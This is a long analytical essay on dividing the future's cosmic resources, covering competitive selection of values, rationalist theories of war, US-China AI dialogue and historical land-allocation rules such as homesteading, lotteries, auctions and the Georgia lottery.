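Locust-like values, which prize growth or power for its own sake, create the hardest problem for the strategy-stealing assumption. Suppose a galaxy contains 100 units of resources, and a settler who burns 90 of them can reach the next galaxy slightly sooner. Two settlers who both want to build cities might burn the 90 units out of fear of each other. This competition is negative-sum, and both would accept a reliable agreement to end it, because each could then build with 100 units per galaxy instead of 10.

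A locust-like settler has no reason to sign, because it wants the 90 units only for speed. The city builder must then burn most of its own resources too or lose the next galaxy. Carlsmith stresses that coordination can end a race that both sides regret, but not one that a participant prefers. Better communication and perfect honesty would make the disagreement clearer but wouldn't resolve it.

Real cases might be less extreme, since Carlsmith treats locust-like values as a matter of degree. A being that liked racing but also wanted something else might accept a bargain. Carlsmith also came to dislike the word "locust" because it encourages people to treat such beings as pests and leave them out of agreements they might have joined. The size of their advantage also depends on physics. If Sandberg is right that probes need only a tiny fraction of a solar system's mass, these beings might gain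 almost nothing by burning whole galaxies.

Locust-like values can begin in an ordinary mind. A trader who first wants money to support a family may come to want it for its own sake, and that change may make the trader richer. If competition continued long enough, many small changes like this could produce a locust without anyone deciding to create one.

### What might survive, and what prevention would cost

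Even a world of unlimited competition might not be empty. Carlsmith points out that actual locusts, which strip their surroundings and can't plan, would be poor competitors. To conquer space, a civilisation would have to understand physics and build excellent ships, so its members would probably be extremely intelligent and its machines very complicated.

Consciousness might come with that intelligence, if any mind that can model itself and its surroundings is conscious, but nobody knows whether this is so. Variety might also survive, because the best strategy often depends on what everyone else is doing. In rock, paper, scissors, no choice can dominate for long, and a future ecosystem could keep changing in a similar way. Beauty is less certain to survive. A gazelle is beautiful partly because it is built to run, but missiles are also built for a function, and few people want a universe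 full of them.

These possibilities make the competitive future less bleak, but not good. Wild animals are conscious and varied, and many starve or are eaten young. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) notes that competition often leads towards cooperation, as in multicellular organisms and human societies. Yet he blames Darwinian competition for all the world's suffering, and doubts that ending it on the largest scale would end suffering. Whoever took control might still cause or permit a great deal.

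We also can't rely on intelligent winners to discover what is right and act on it. Carlsmith imagines a part of mathematics in which false beliefs make people more powerful. General intelligence would push them towards the truth, but strong enough selection could produce minds with a blind spot for that subject. Moral knowledge might disappear in the same way if acting on it put people at a disadvantage, or it might survive in minds that no longer cared about it.

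The obvious response is to stop the most dangerous competitors from appearing, for example by banning locust-like minds or limiting how fast anyone could reproduce, arm or settle new places. This would be easier before such minds had any power. But a society would have to watch for them everywhere, and its rulers would decide who counted as dangerous. Those rulers could easily apply the label to a political opponent or an unpopular religion.

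Some pessimists think competition arises wherever things vary and some last longer than others. Stopping all of it would then require what Carlsmith calls "fractal totalitarianism", meaning control at every scale from empires down to the parts of a mind. He doesn't think all competition has to stop, since modern economies already allow some kinds and forbid others. But he worries that even limited controls could protect bad institutions from pressure and freeze values that are still far from mature. He wants our descendants to be free to reach conclusions that would make us uncomfortable, which is hard to reconcile with a rule against dangerous changes of mind.

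### Selection inside a settled share

When shares of territory are settled, an owner can't gain more by growing faster. A locust-like owner with one galaxy can use it up as quickly as it likes, but its neighbours don't have to use up theirs to keep pace. They still need defences against it, but its values don't spread just because it grows fast.

Selection can continue within each share through births. Suppose a galaxy's constitution gives every resident a vote, and 1 per cent of the residents belong to a movement that doubles in size every 20 years. If everyone else's numbers stay the same, the movement has a majority after 140 years. It can then change how the whole galaxy uses its resources without moving the border. An owner could prevent this by limiting births or making the constitution unchangeable, but either would somewhat restrict the residents' freedom.

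Persuasion can do the same thing faster. Ideas that are easy to pass on will spread whether or not they are true, and a neighbour that is forbidden to send soldiers could still send missionaries. Even an owner who avoids both problems must eventually hand over control to an heir, a copy or a much-altered later self. Over millions of years, a share could go through many such handovers, and the values that ended up in control might be the ones that were best at getting control.

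People disagree about whether this pressure would ever end through decoupling, the point at which values no longer have to compete well to survive. People who expect decoupling think advanced minds will be able to preserve their goals exactly. A program can check its copies for errors, doesn't age, and could in principle inspect its successor before giving it power. If each generation shared the last one's goals perfectly, the initial mixture of values would last indefinitely. A patient mind could use the most competitive strategy for as long as necessary, then use what it gained to pursue its original goals.

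People who doubt this reply that checking a successor takes time. Suppose one AI spends a year making sure its improved successor will share its goals, while another switches its successor on at once because it accepts almost any descendant being powerful. The second gets a year's head start with every new design. Similarly, some colonies broke away from the countries that founded them but still spread those countries' languages and customs much further than a more cautious policy would have done. Too little checking is also a disadvantage, since an AI whose descendants are nothing like it hasn't spread its values. Competition might therefore favour values that change slowly but continually.

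Present AI systems don't keep their goals in one place, though a future system might be built with its goals in a separate component that stays the same while everything else improves. Even then, the same instruction could come to mean something different to a mind that understood the world in a new way. Bostrom raises a similar difficulty for uploads. Copying errors are easy to prevent, but growth, learning and new combinations of abilities can change someone's character in ways nobody predicted. He suggests a safety pact, in which you authorise trusted friends to reverse a change to your mind if they think your earlier self would have rejected it. An unaltered copy of yourself could also do this.

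Even under a single world authority, departments, officials or component programs could compete, and those best at getting resources might come to run it. If the authority suppressed all such competition, it might decay until it could no longer govern.

Careless successors have the greatest advantage when there is a lot of unclaimed territory, because whoever gets there first can multiply quickly. Where everything already has an owner, the average lineage can't grow, and rushing gains less. A complete partition would remove the frontier in space, although new technologies would still open other kinds of frontier. It would also make caution less of a disadvantage, because an AI that spent a year checking its successor would get its improvements a year late but still own its galaxy.

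If values never became fully stable, the founders of a partition would have less control over the future than they expected. A galaxy secured for the worship of one god might belong to atheists a million years later. A galaxy would also be less likely to stay devoted to something worthless forever. Carlsmith thinks a grand bargain that gave everyone an enforced slice of the future might not be so bad, but he questions whether anyone could make commitments that last through enormous change. The parties would probably have to sign while technology was still advancing, so they would be making promises for successors whose minds they couldn't yet predict.

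## Would rivals agree to an early division?

States have often fought ruinous wars over things they could have shared, like heirs who spend half the value of a house on lawyers. Anyone who hopes for an early division of the future's resources has to explain why the parties would agree to one when so many past rivals have not.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this puzzle central to the modern study of war. He argues that the lack of a government above states explains why they can fight, but not why sensible leaders would choose to when a bargain would leave both sides with more.

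### Which divisions beat a war

Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1. If they fight, A has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it, and the war costs each side 0.1. War is therefore worth 0.5 to A (0.6 − 0.1) and 0.3 to B (0.4 − 0.1). A does better with any share above 0.5, and B does better as long as A's share is below 0.7, so any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 beats war for both. In general, if *p* is A's chance of winning, the bargaining range runs from

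*p* − A's cost of war to *p* + B's cost of war.

The range exists because fighting harms both sides, and it widens as that harm grows. Where the range falls depends on the rivals' relative power, not on fairness. If A's chance of winning rose to 90 per cent, B might have to accept a division that gives it nothing.

Fearon's result depends on three assumptions, which he considers fairly weak: the two sides know there is some true probability of victory, even if they disagree about what it is; neither side likes gambling for its own sake; and the prize can be divided in any proportion.

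In this model, the losses from war are relative to the value of the prize, which matters if the prize is most of the reachable universe. For someone who values every galaxy equally, a war that devastated the Earth but left space untouched might destroy less than a billionth of what was at stake. The bargaining range would then be so narrow that the slightest misjudgement could keep the rivals from finding it. Someone who mainly wanted a safe life on Earth would lose nearly everything they valued in the same war, and would accept almost any division to avoid it.

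### Secrets and bluffs

Rivals may fail to agree because each has private information about its own weapons, plans and willingness to fight. If A and B are each 90 per cent sure of winning, each will demand at least 0.8 of the total, and no division can satisfy both. They could resolve the disagreement by comparing what they know, but each has a reason to mislead the other.

Suppose A doesn't know how much war would harm B. A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that war would harm B by 0.3, and a 40 per cent chance that it would harm B by only 0.1. If A demands 0.7, B will accept in either case. If A demands 0.9, B will accept only if the harm would be 0.3, and otherwise there will be a war, which is worth 0.5 to A. The larger demand gives A 0.74 on average (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5), so A makes it and runs a 40 per cent risk of war. B could say that war would do it little harm, but A couldn't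 rely on this, because B would say the same if the harm would be large.

German leaders faced this problem in July 1914. Russia warned them that it wouldn't tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia, but they knew Russia had a reason to say so even if it would back down. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A state can make a warning more convincing by mobilising troops or staking its leaders' reputations on it, but such steps may make war more likely.

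Sometimes a state can't reveal its strength without losing it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It might have won concessions by convincing the Russians of its strength, but explaining how it planned to win would have helped them prepare. A government with a secret lead in AI could face the same problem.

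However, better information doesn't always bring peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, notes that Britain became more willing to fight Germany as it learned more about Hitler's aims. Civil wars can also continue for years after both sides have a good idea of each other's strength. In such cases, the two sides may understand each other well but still be unable to make a lasting bargain.

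### Prizes that seem impossible to share

Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war, but he doubts that many prizes are really indivisible. Only one person can hold a throne at a time, and the Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would be king of Spain, though apparently nobody suggested that the candidates take turns. The side that gives way can also receive money or a concession on something else. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and Mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts among their families.

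Powell argues that two sides can reach an agreement even when the prize is completely indivisible. If one side had a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they could draw lots with the same odds and avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser might refuse to accept the result. Powell compares this to arbitration in a contract dispute, which saves the parties the expense of a trial only if neither can go to court afterwards. He therefore treats indivisibility as a kind of commitment problem, meaning that a party can't bind itself to keep a bargain once it would gain by breaking it.

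A lottery for everything would also end rivalry without preserving pluralism, since one set of values would win everything. Space is much easier to divide than a position only one person can hold, such as a throne. Control of the first superintelligent AI might be harder to share, but whoever had it could still promise the others part of what the AI produced. This would again depend on a promise the winner might later be strong enough to break.

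Some people also refuse to put a price on what they care about. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, notes that offering people money for a concession on a sacred value can make them less willing to compromise. They seem more open to making the concession in return for one on another sacred value. If so, a religious community might refuse to give up a holy site in exchange for a thousand galaxies, but consider doing so if its other holy sites were permanently protected.

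### Why a side that is losing ground may fight

Commitment problems are most serious when power is shifting. In a simplified version of Powell's argument, two rivals, A and B, have income worth 1 to divide in each of two periods. The winner of a war in the first period gets the income from both periods, and any war costs each side 0.1. A has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war in the first period but only a 30 per cent chance in the second.

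If A fights now, it expects 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it waits, B can give it at most the entire first-period income of 1. In the second period, war would be worth only 0.2 to A (0.3 − 0.1), so B needs to offer no more than that. A can therefore expect at most 1.2 from peace.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Peace without binding promises, if B gives A all the income of the first period | 1.2 | 0.8 |
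| A division that someone can enforce | 1.5 to 1.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

B would promise A another 0.5 in the second period to prevent the war. But by then A would be too weak to stop B from offering 0.2 instead. A knows this in advance, so it attacks, even though neither side has misunderstood the other and both would have preferred the enforceable division.

This result holds even if A, rather than B, makes the later offer. A could then demand up to 0.4, because war would be worth 0.6 to B. A would get at most 1.4 in total, still less than the 1.5 it expects from fighting.

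Fearon emphasises that A attacks because it expects B to use its new strength to impose a worse peace, even if it doesn't fear that B will attack it later. B could prevent the attack by limiting its own growth. If A's chance of winning in the second period were 60 per cent or more, A would get at least 0.5 then, and a total of 1.5 would be enough to keep it from attacking. Fearon suggests that European powers once did something similar when states that gained territory let their rivals take some too.

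Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails if the shift in power is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting. In the example, the value of war to B rises from 0.3 to 0.6 between the periods, while a war in the first period would destroy only 0.2. A slow change is less dangerous than a fast one because it gives the sides time to adjust their bargain in small steps.

An early division therefore needs enforcement that still works after the balance of power shifts. If superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable, as Forethought expects, B could bind itself to the later payment. But this would help only if both sides had access to such AI before the balance shifted, and the arrival of superintelligence might itself shift it.

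### First strikes, strategic places and ambitious leaders

A large advantage to attacking first can cause the same trouble. Suppose A's chance of winning is 75 per cent if it strikes first and 45 per cent if B does. Subtracting the 0.1 that each side still loses by fighting, striking first is worth 0.65 to A and 0.45 to B. A peaceful division would have to provide 1.1 in total to satisfy both, but the prize is worth only 1. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself. European leaders greatly overestimated the benefits of attacking first in 1914, yet they had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks a first-strike advantage is more likely to make other problems worse by narrowing the range of possible bargains.

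The terms of a division can also change the balance of power. Powell's examples include the Golan Heights, which give a military advantage to whoever holds them. In one of Fearon's later models, states that can give up territory a little at a time never fight, because each concession changes the balance only slightly. Powell shows that a large enough sudden shift in power can lead to war. A division of space might face this problem if one side's share included the asteroids or launch sites it needed to seize the rest.

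Keeping the peace also takes resources, and sometimes it seems to take more than a war would. In the example with a prize worth 1, the two sides lose 0.2 in total by fighting. If they had to spend more than 0.2 guarding the border, no division would leave both better off than a war that removed one of them for good. President Eisenhower had a similar worry in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union might eventually drive the United States to war or dictatorship. He wrote that the country might then have to consider whether its duty to future generations was to start the war at the best moment.

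The people who sign an agreement may also have different interests from the country they represent. In Powell's model, a country has a ruling faction and an opposition, and this difference can prevent a deal. As an invented example, suppose war destroys a fifth of the prize and the country has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Giving it between 48 and 68 per cent of the prize would then be better than war for both countries. But the ruling faction gets 80 per cent of the country's share if it stays in power and only 20 per cent if it loses power. Its chance of staying in power is 50 per cent after a peaceful settlement and 90 per cent after a victory.

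A settlement giving the country a share *x* is worth 0.5*x* to the faction. War is worth about 0.36, because victory would make the faction's position much safer. The faction will therefore refuse any share below 0.71, which is more than the other country will give. The same could be true of a company's managers or a military government negotiating over space. A settlement would have to secure the leaders' own future as well as their country's share, and it might be hard to defend giving them that benefit.

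None of these obstacles makes war certain. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so whether a particular crisis ends in war is partly a matter of chance. Many rivals reach a settlement even when they keep secrets from each other and their relative power is shifting.

### Deciding before anyone knows who will win

Before a contest is decided, the eventual winner may be glad to give up part of the prize in exchange for certainty, but afterward the winner doesn't need to offer the loser anything.

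Suppose Maria and Omar each have an even chance of controlling everything, and competing would use up no resources. Omar has linear values, so he wants at least half of everything in place of his gamble. Maria's values are closer to satiable. The value she gets is the square root of her share, so the first galaxies matter much more to her than the last. Controlling everything is worth 1 to her, so an even chance of it is worth 0.5, the same as a guaranteed quarter (√0.25 = 0.5). She will therefore accept any share above a quarter. Together, their minimum shares add up to three quarters, which leaves a quarter to divide between them or use for enforcement.

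This opportunity shrinks as the likely winner becomes clearer:

| Maria's chance of winning | Smallest share Maria would accept | Largest share Omar would give her |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

If Maria knows she will lose, she will accept any offer, but Omar has no selfish reason to give her even one star. If she knows she will win, she has no selfish reason to give him any. An early agreement is therefore easiest while the parties are still very uncertain about who will win.

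Two people like Maria would gain even more from an agreement, since each would get about 0.71 from half, compared with 0.5 from the gamble. Tomasik also considers the opposite case, an agent who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, so half the universe's matter is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. This agent would want about 71 per cent of the matter in exchange for an even chance of getting it all. Two of them could therefore never agree on a division, though they might accept Powell's lottery. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

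Wealth can also make people harder to satisfy. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought consider people who strongly want some basic goods and have a weaker, linear desire for more resources. If they bargained now, the basic goods might give them most of what they want. Once they are very rich, they will already have those goods and will bargain only over additional resources.

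Suppose a safe home is worth 100 to Maria's brother Luis and takes up almost no space. Owning the whole universe would be worth another 10, and he values each part of it equally. While he is poor, an even chance of everything is worth 55 to him, because he might end up without the home, so he would rather take the home alone. But if economic growth later makes his home safe whatever happens, the same gamble is worth 105, and he will want half the universe to give it up.

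Forethought doubts that greater wealth would make people generous enough for waiting to do no harm. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, but they give away only around $50 billion a year. They may become more generous as they get richer, or they may want galaxies as collector's items.

Luis might later regret the early bargain, though, because he gave up so much for a home that everyone now has, and his children might see no reason to respect the agreement. A very unequal division that people readily sign when they are poor and insecure can be hard to defend once they aren't.

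### Why a growing movement might wait

Tomasik's main argument for compromise works even if nobody dislikes risk. He imagines two groups racing to control the first artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can). Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to stop wild animals from suffering. Each side has an even chance of winning, so if victory is worth 100 and defeat is worth nothing, each expects 50 from the race.

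The ecologists and welfarists might do better by giving each side what it cares about most. The ecologists may care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects. The welfarists could remove much of the suffering where the ecologists would mind least, and preserve some of every species. Tomasik supposes that such a compromise might be worth 60 to each side, compared with 50 if they kept competing.

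Tomasik accepts that stronger groups will get more, even if this seems unfair. If the ecologists had an 80 per cent chance of winning, the race would be worth 80 to them and 20 to the welfarists. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard way to choose among possible compromises, picks the one with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. In his example, it gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34.

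But potential for growth matters as well as current strength. Tomasik thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small now but could grow a lot, so he wouldn't want it to settle early for too little. He compares this to a startup deciding whether to sell. Groupon turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google in 2010, and by 2012 it was worth less than that. Waiting is risky, and a movement that would be satisfied with a modest share has less reason to take the risk.

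A growing movement might be able to agree to a division of power now, rather than wait, if everyone agreed on its prospects. Suppose it has 10 per cent of all power today and an even chance of growing to 40 per cent or disappearing. Its expected share is 20 per cent, and its rivals could offer it that now. But if the movement puts its chance of growth at 80 per cent while its rivals put it at 20 per cent, it will ask for 32 per cent and they will offer 8. They could agree to let its share depend on its later size, but that would encourage everyone to recruit as hard as possible before the count.

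To its rivals, the movement is like B in Powell's example. If they expect it to become strong and demand much more, they have a reason to suppress it while they still can. The movement might then be safer accepting less than it hopes to win later, provided the agreement protects it in the meantime.

Tomasik wants humanity to finish bargaining before it sends self-copying probes to other stars. The cluster of galaxies around ours is 110 million light years across, so a delegate's message could take 55 million years to reach a meeting at its centre, and the decision would take as long to travel back. He suggests two kinds of early agreement. Each group could receive its own region, or every probe could carry the same compromise between all their values. With identical probes, nobody would gain by settling more than their fair share, because every new settlement would serve everyone's values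 in the same proportions. Much of the pluralism would then exist within each settlement instead of between settlements.

### What the United States and China are discussing

Governments have started to negotiate about advanced AI, but on narrower questions. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, even as President Trump rejected guardrails in public. Later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue regularly, covering AI's risks and benefits, and to open a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In China's account of the talks, President Xi said the two countries could work together to prevent the misuse of AI.

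The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had discussed superintelligence but not how to define it. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

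None of the terms in these reports would divide long-run resources or fix either country's future share of power. The detailed proposals for doing that come from research organisations and individual writers. The talks are about making competition less dangerous, and the competition continues. BigGo Finance noted that the United States had tightened its export restrictions on advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. If those restrictions work, they will weaken China's position in any later bargain.

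An incident channel can still prevent some wars. If both governments want to avoid fighting but each fears that a malfunction is the start of an attack, a quick and truthful explanation helps both. The channel would do much less to show how far each would go to win, since both have reasons to bluff about that. It also can't bind a government that expects to be much stronger in a few years.

Rivals could find it hard to agree on when to divide space. If SpaceX gives the United States the dominance in rocket launches that the *ForeCast* episode described, China would do best to seek a division before then. The United States would be tempted to wait, like Tomasik's growing movement. But if China expected almost nothing from a later bargain, it would have more reason to take risks now, so the United States might be wise to offer it an enforceable share while both still have something to gain.

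## How could shares be set without starting a race for them?

Suppose the United States and China agree to divide the solar system in 2035, in proportion to the number of rockets each has on New Year's Day. The agreement removes the need to fight over asteroids, but it gives both countries a reason to build as many rockets as they can before then.

In the contest model, two rivals for a prize worth 100 each spent 25 and came out 25 ahead on average. The figures are the same if they instead divide the prize in proportion to what each has spent. Each then gets half the prize for certain instead of an even chance of all of it, but they still spend just as much, because they compete for their shares before the prize is divided.

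Two sides dividing a prize of 100 waste less if less of the prize depends on strength. If they split half of it equally and half in proportion to spending, each spends 12.5 and keeps 37.5. If they split all of it equally, neither has a reason to spend anything, and each keeps 50. But a side that expects to win a war easily will refuse an equal split, so a rule that ignores strength may never come into force.

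The parties could also base shares on what each held on a past date, since nobody can now change what they held then. This works best when nobody expects it, because people who expect the same method next time will start building up their holdings early, much as fishing crews may catch more in the hope of a larger quota.

### Land for whoever gets there first

*The Race for Property Rights* (1990), by the economists Terry Anderson and Peter Hill, examines this problem in the American government's giveaway of western land. Under the Homestead Act of 1862, a settler could claim 160 acres for a small fee and owned them after living there and farming for five years. Since the land was almost free, settlers competed by arriving early, sometimes before a farm could support them.

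Suppose a farm will be worth 100 once a railway arrives in 1880, and living there before then costs a family 10 a year. The best time to move is 1880. But if the first family to arrive gets the farm, one will come in 1879 to beat the others, and another in 1878 to beat that one. Ignoring interest, the race pushes the move back to 1870, when ten years of costs equal the farm's whole value. If the government auctioned the farm instead, the winner might also pay nearly 100, but the government could spend that money, and the family could stay at home until 1880.

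The loss is smaller if one family is much better at pioneering. If it loses only 5 a year, it can arrive just before 1870, when no other family would want to, and still gain about 50. The government may also have wanted a rush. Douglas Allen argued in 1991 that homesteading was a cheap way to hold territory, because dense settlement made the land easier to defend against Native nations and other claimants.

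European governments adopted a similar rule for Africa at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85. A power that took new territory on the African coast had to notify the others and keep enough authority there to protect existing rights. This requirement, known as effective occupation, was supposed to prevent quarrels over claims that existed only on paper. It also meant that every government needed officials and soldiers in the territory it claimed.

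In 1896 a French expedition of about 150 men set out from the Atlantic coast to occupy a fort at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, and arrived two years later. A much larger British force arrived two months after that, and the two countries came close to war before France withdrew. Europeans controlled roughly a tenth of Africa in 1880 and about nine tenths by 1914. No African ruler had a seat at the conference. The scramble had started before the conference, and the rule formally covered only new coastal claims, so the rule explains only part of the rush.

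Being first on the Moon might matter less than being first in Africa. In *Could a first mover lock everyone out of outer space?*, Stone, Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) estimate that if a country filled useful orbits with data centres or took the best lunar sites, its rivals would have to pay about $49–73 billion more for a comparable presence in space. That is only 5–7 per cent more on a project costing around $1 trillion. Shooting down rivals' rockets at launch would keep them out much more effectively, and a system to attempt this might cost $150–390 billion to set up. A rule based on first occupation could therefore tempt a country to stop others from leaving Earth, because that would increase its final share more than getting to the Moon quickly.

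### What each rule rewards

Every way of setting shares gives people a reason to gain whatever it counts.

| Rule | What people would rush to gain | Who would tend to lose |
|---|---|---|
| First occupation | An early arrival, even a wasteful one | Latecomers, and anyone already there whose rights the rule ignores |
| Bargaining strength | Weapons, allies and the ability to do harm | The weak |
| Existing wealth | Money before the cut-off date | The poor and people born later |
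| Equal shares per person | Children, converts or copies of oneself | People the census leaves out, and powerful people who expected more |
| Auction | Money to bid with | People with little cash, unless they receive some of the proceeds |
| Lottery | Extra entries | Most of the entrants, if there are few prizes |
| Release in stages | Whatever counts in the next stage | People who need resources soon |

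Some of these races do more harm than others. A baker who wants to be rich before shares are set has to sell a lot of bread, which is good for everyone who eats it. An arms manufacturer or a company that skips safety tests may get rich in ways that leave others worse off. *Least Delusional AI Investor Said He's Saving Money to Buy Entire Galaxies* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Leopold Aschenbrenner, founder of the investment firm Situational Awareness, was saving to buy galaxies. If many investors expected their wealth to become permanent on the day superintelligence arrives, they would have good reason to take large risks beforehand and to fight any safety rule that might delay their profits.

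Equal shares make money and weapons much less useful, but they make the size of a group more important. A religion that won a billion converts before the count would control far more of space afterwards. One commenter on *ai 2040 plan a*, the forum post announcing the scenario, objects that equal shares would give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. One reply is that the obvious alternative is an all-out struggle to control what everyone believes. Europeans fought many wars over religion before they found that agreeing to leave one another alone worked better.

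An auction replaces the wasted effort of a race with a payment that somebody else can use. But it favours people who are already rich, unless everyone receives the same number of bidding tokens or an equal part of the money raised. Bidders can also cheat, as squatters did in the American Midwest when they formed claim clubs that threatened outsiders who tried to bid for the land they occupied.

The government tried three of these rules within two decades in what is now Oklahoma. On 22 April 1889, about 50,000 people waited at the border until noon and then raced for farms, though some had already slipped in and hidden. For another opening in 1901, officials held a lottery instead, and more than 160,000 people registered for about 13,000 farms. In 1906 the government sold another large tract by sealed bids. Each change made the division more orderly for the settlers, but all the land had come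 from Native nations, who lost it under all three rules.

A lottery could also help once everyone had an equal claim. The reachable universe contains enough matter for about 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way, or two and a half for each person alive. Nobody needs to go without, but some galaxies are closer than others. If chance decides who gets which, nobody gains by arriving early or lobbying officials.

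### Can trade correct a bad start?

If people can trade freely, the first allocation of resources may have little effect on how they are used. Someone who receives land they can't use well can sell it to a neighbour who can. The strong form of this idea is the Coase theorem, which holds that when bargaining costs nothing, resources end up in their most productive use no matter who first owns them. The theorem is about efficiency rather than fairness, since the first owner still gets richer.

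Georgia is an unusually good test. In 1795 the state's legislators, many of whom had taken bribes, sold about 35 million acres to land companies for $500,000. After voters voted them out, the next legislature cancelled the sale, and from 1805 the state gave away most of its newly opened land by lottery. Surveyors divided the land into squares whose size varied by district, so a winner might receive 202.5 acres in one district and 490 in another.

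Hoyt Bleakley and Joseph Ferrie used these differences in *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem in the Short- and Long-Run* (2014). They found that the size of the original squares predicted the size of farms almost one for one for 50 to 80 years, and that the effect gradually disappeared over about 150 years. If trade had worked quickly, farmers would soon have joined small squares or split large ones, and similar land on either side of a district line would have had farms of similar size. Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that the poor fit between squares and farms reduced the value of land in the area by about 20 per cent in the late nineteenth century.

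In the lottery of 1832, about one in five entrants won a parcel of Cherokee land, which he could sell at once. *Up from Poverty?* (2013) compares the wealth of winners and losers in the 1850 census. Winners were richer on average, by about as much as the typical man owned. But the gain mostly moved men from the middle to the top. Very poor men were nearly as common among winners as among losers, so an equal chance at a valuable asset did little to prevent severe poverty.

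The Cherokee still lived on this land when Georgia gave it away. In 1838 American soldiers forced them west, and thousands died. Trade among the winners could make the farms more productive, but it couldn't return the land to the Cherokee.

Future owners might trade much faster than Georgia's farmers did, because AI brokers could find partners and negotiate very cheaply. But they might also live for millions of years and refuse to sell, whereas in Georgia each new generation had a chance to rearrange the land when the previous one died. Neither possibility justifies dividing shares carelessly and relying on trade to repair the result, and trade can't correct unfairness in the original division.

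### AI 2040's plan for space

The most detailed recent proposal is the Space Governance Plan, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a supplement to *AI 2040*, under the heading "Speculative Analysis". In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, says the team left this material out of the main text because a plan for auctioning galaxies might seem odd to readers in Washington. In the scenario, space is divided after 2040. Superintelligent AI systems first solve what philosophical problems they can, then help governments plan the settlement of space.

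As critics and supporters describe it, the plan gives everyone a claim worth, on average, about one ten-billionth of the reachable universe, which they can later sell. Settlers may not practise slavery or torture, although, according to the plan, defining torture may require help from advanced AI. Each probe could carry a superintelligent guardian to protect other people's property, an idea that Forethought later developed. A tenth of all resources could go to people who had behaved altruistically.

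The plan warns that if people expect shares to follow bargaining power, they will spend the critical years before the division improving their positions instead of cooperating on safety. Equal claims would remove much of this incentive, but the reward for altruism would bring some of it back, because people would compete to do whatever the judges counted as altruism. A billionaire might fund a hospital mainly to win a few thousand galaxies. This competition would be useful if the judges could recognise good works, but harmful if they mostly noticed publicity.

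### Should anyone be able to sell a galaxy?

Once people can sell their claims, the wealth they held before the division matters again. How much it matters depends on the price. Suppose all 20 billion galaxies were together worth as much as everything people own today, or about $500 trillion. Each would cost $25,000, and the world's billionaires, who have about $16 trillion, could buy only 3 per cent of them. If galaxies sold for $250 each, the billionaires could buy every one and have $11 trillion left.

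One commenter on *ai 2040 plan a* doubts that there would be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of owners, even if most cared little about their part of the universe. Whether this is right could depend on when owners sell. In the scenario, governments pay every citizen a dividend that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Someone who needs money for an operation might sell two galaxies for $500, but would have no need to with an income of $1.6 million a year. The plan therefore considers a waiting period before sales, though it calls this somewhat paternalistic. Very low prices would also make the sales less secure, since a later government could cancel them as unfair, as Georgia's legislature did.

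The critic who proposed inalienable shares thinks a waiting period isn't enough. On this view, extra galaxies are more than luxuries, because energy limits how long a mind can keep running. The owner of a thousand galaxies might live a thousand times as long as the owner of one. Being rich by today's standards would then be little comfort to someone facing a much earlier death because of how wealth happened to be distributed when superintelligence arrived. The law already stops people from selling some things that protect their future, such as their organs, their liberty and, in the United States, their Social Security benefits.

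A ban on sales would also stop trades that help both sides. Some people have no use for a distant galaxy and would much rather have a house by the sea. The critic expects nearly everyone to find a use for their share eventually, even if they only have machines mine it and send the output home. This seems plausible for nearby stars but not for a galaxy billions of light years away, because nothing useful might ever arrive from there.

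Releasing resources in stages avoids making one decade's distribution of wealth permanent. The plan mentions distributing 10 per cent now, another 10 per cent in a century, another in a millennium, and so on. In the contest model, two rivals would spend only 2.5 each on a first stage worth 10, compared with 25 each on a prize of 100. But if every later stage was also a contest, they would spend the same total. They would spend more than 2.5 each on the first stage if winning it gave them an advantage in the rest. Delay therefore saves effort only if people use the time to agree on a better rule.

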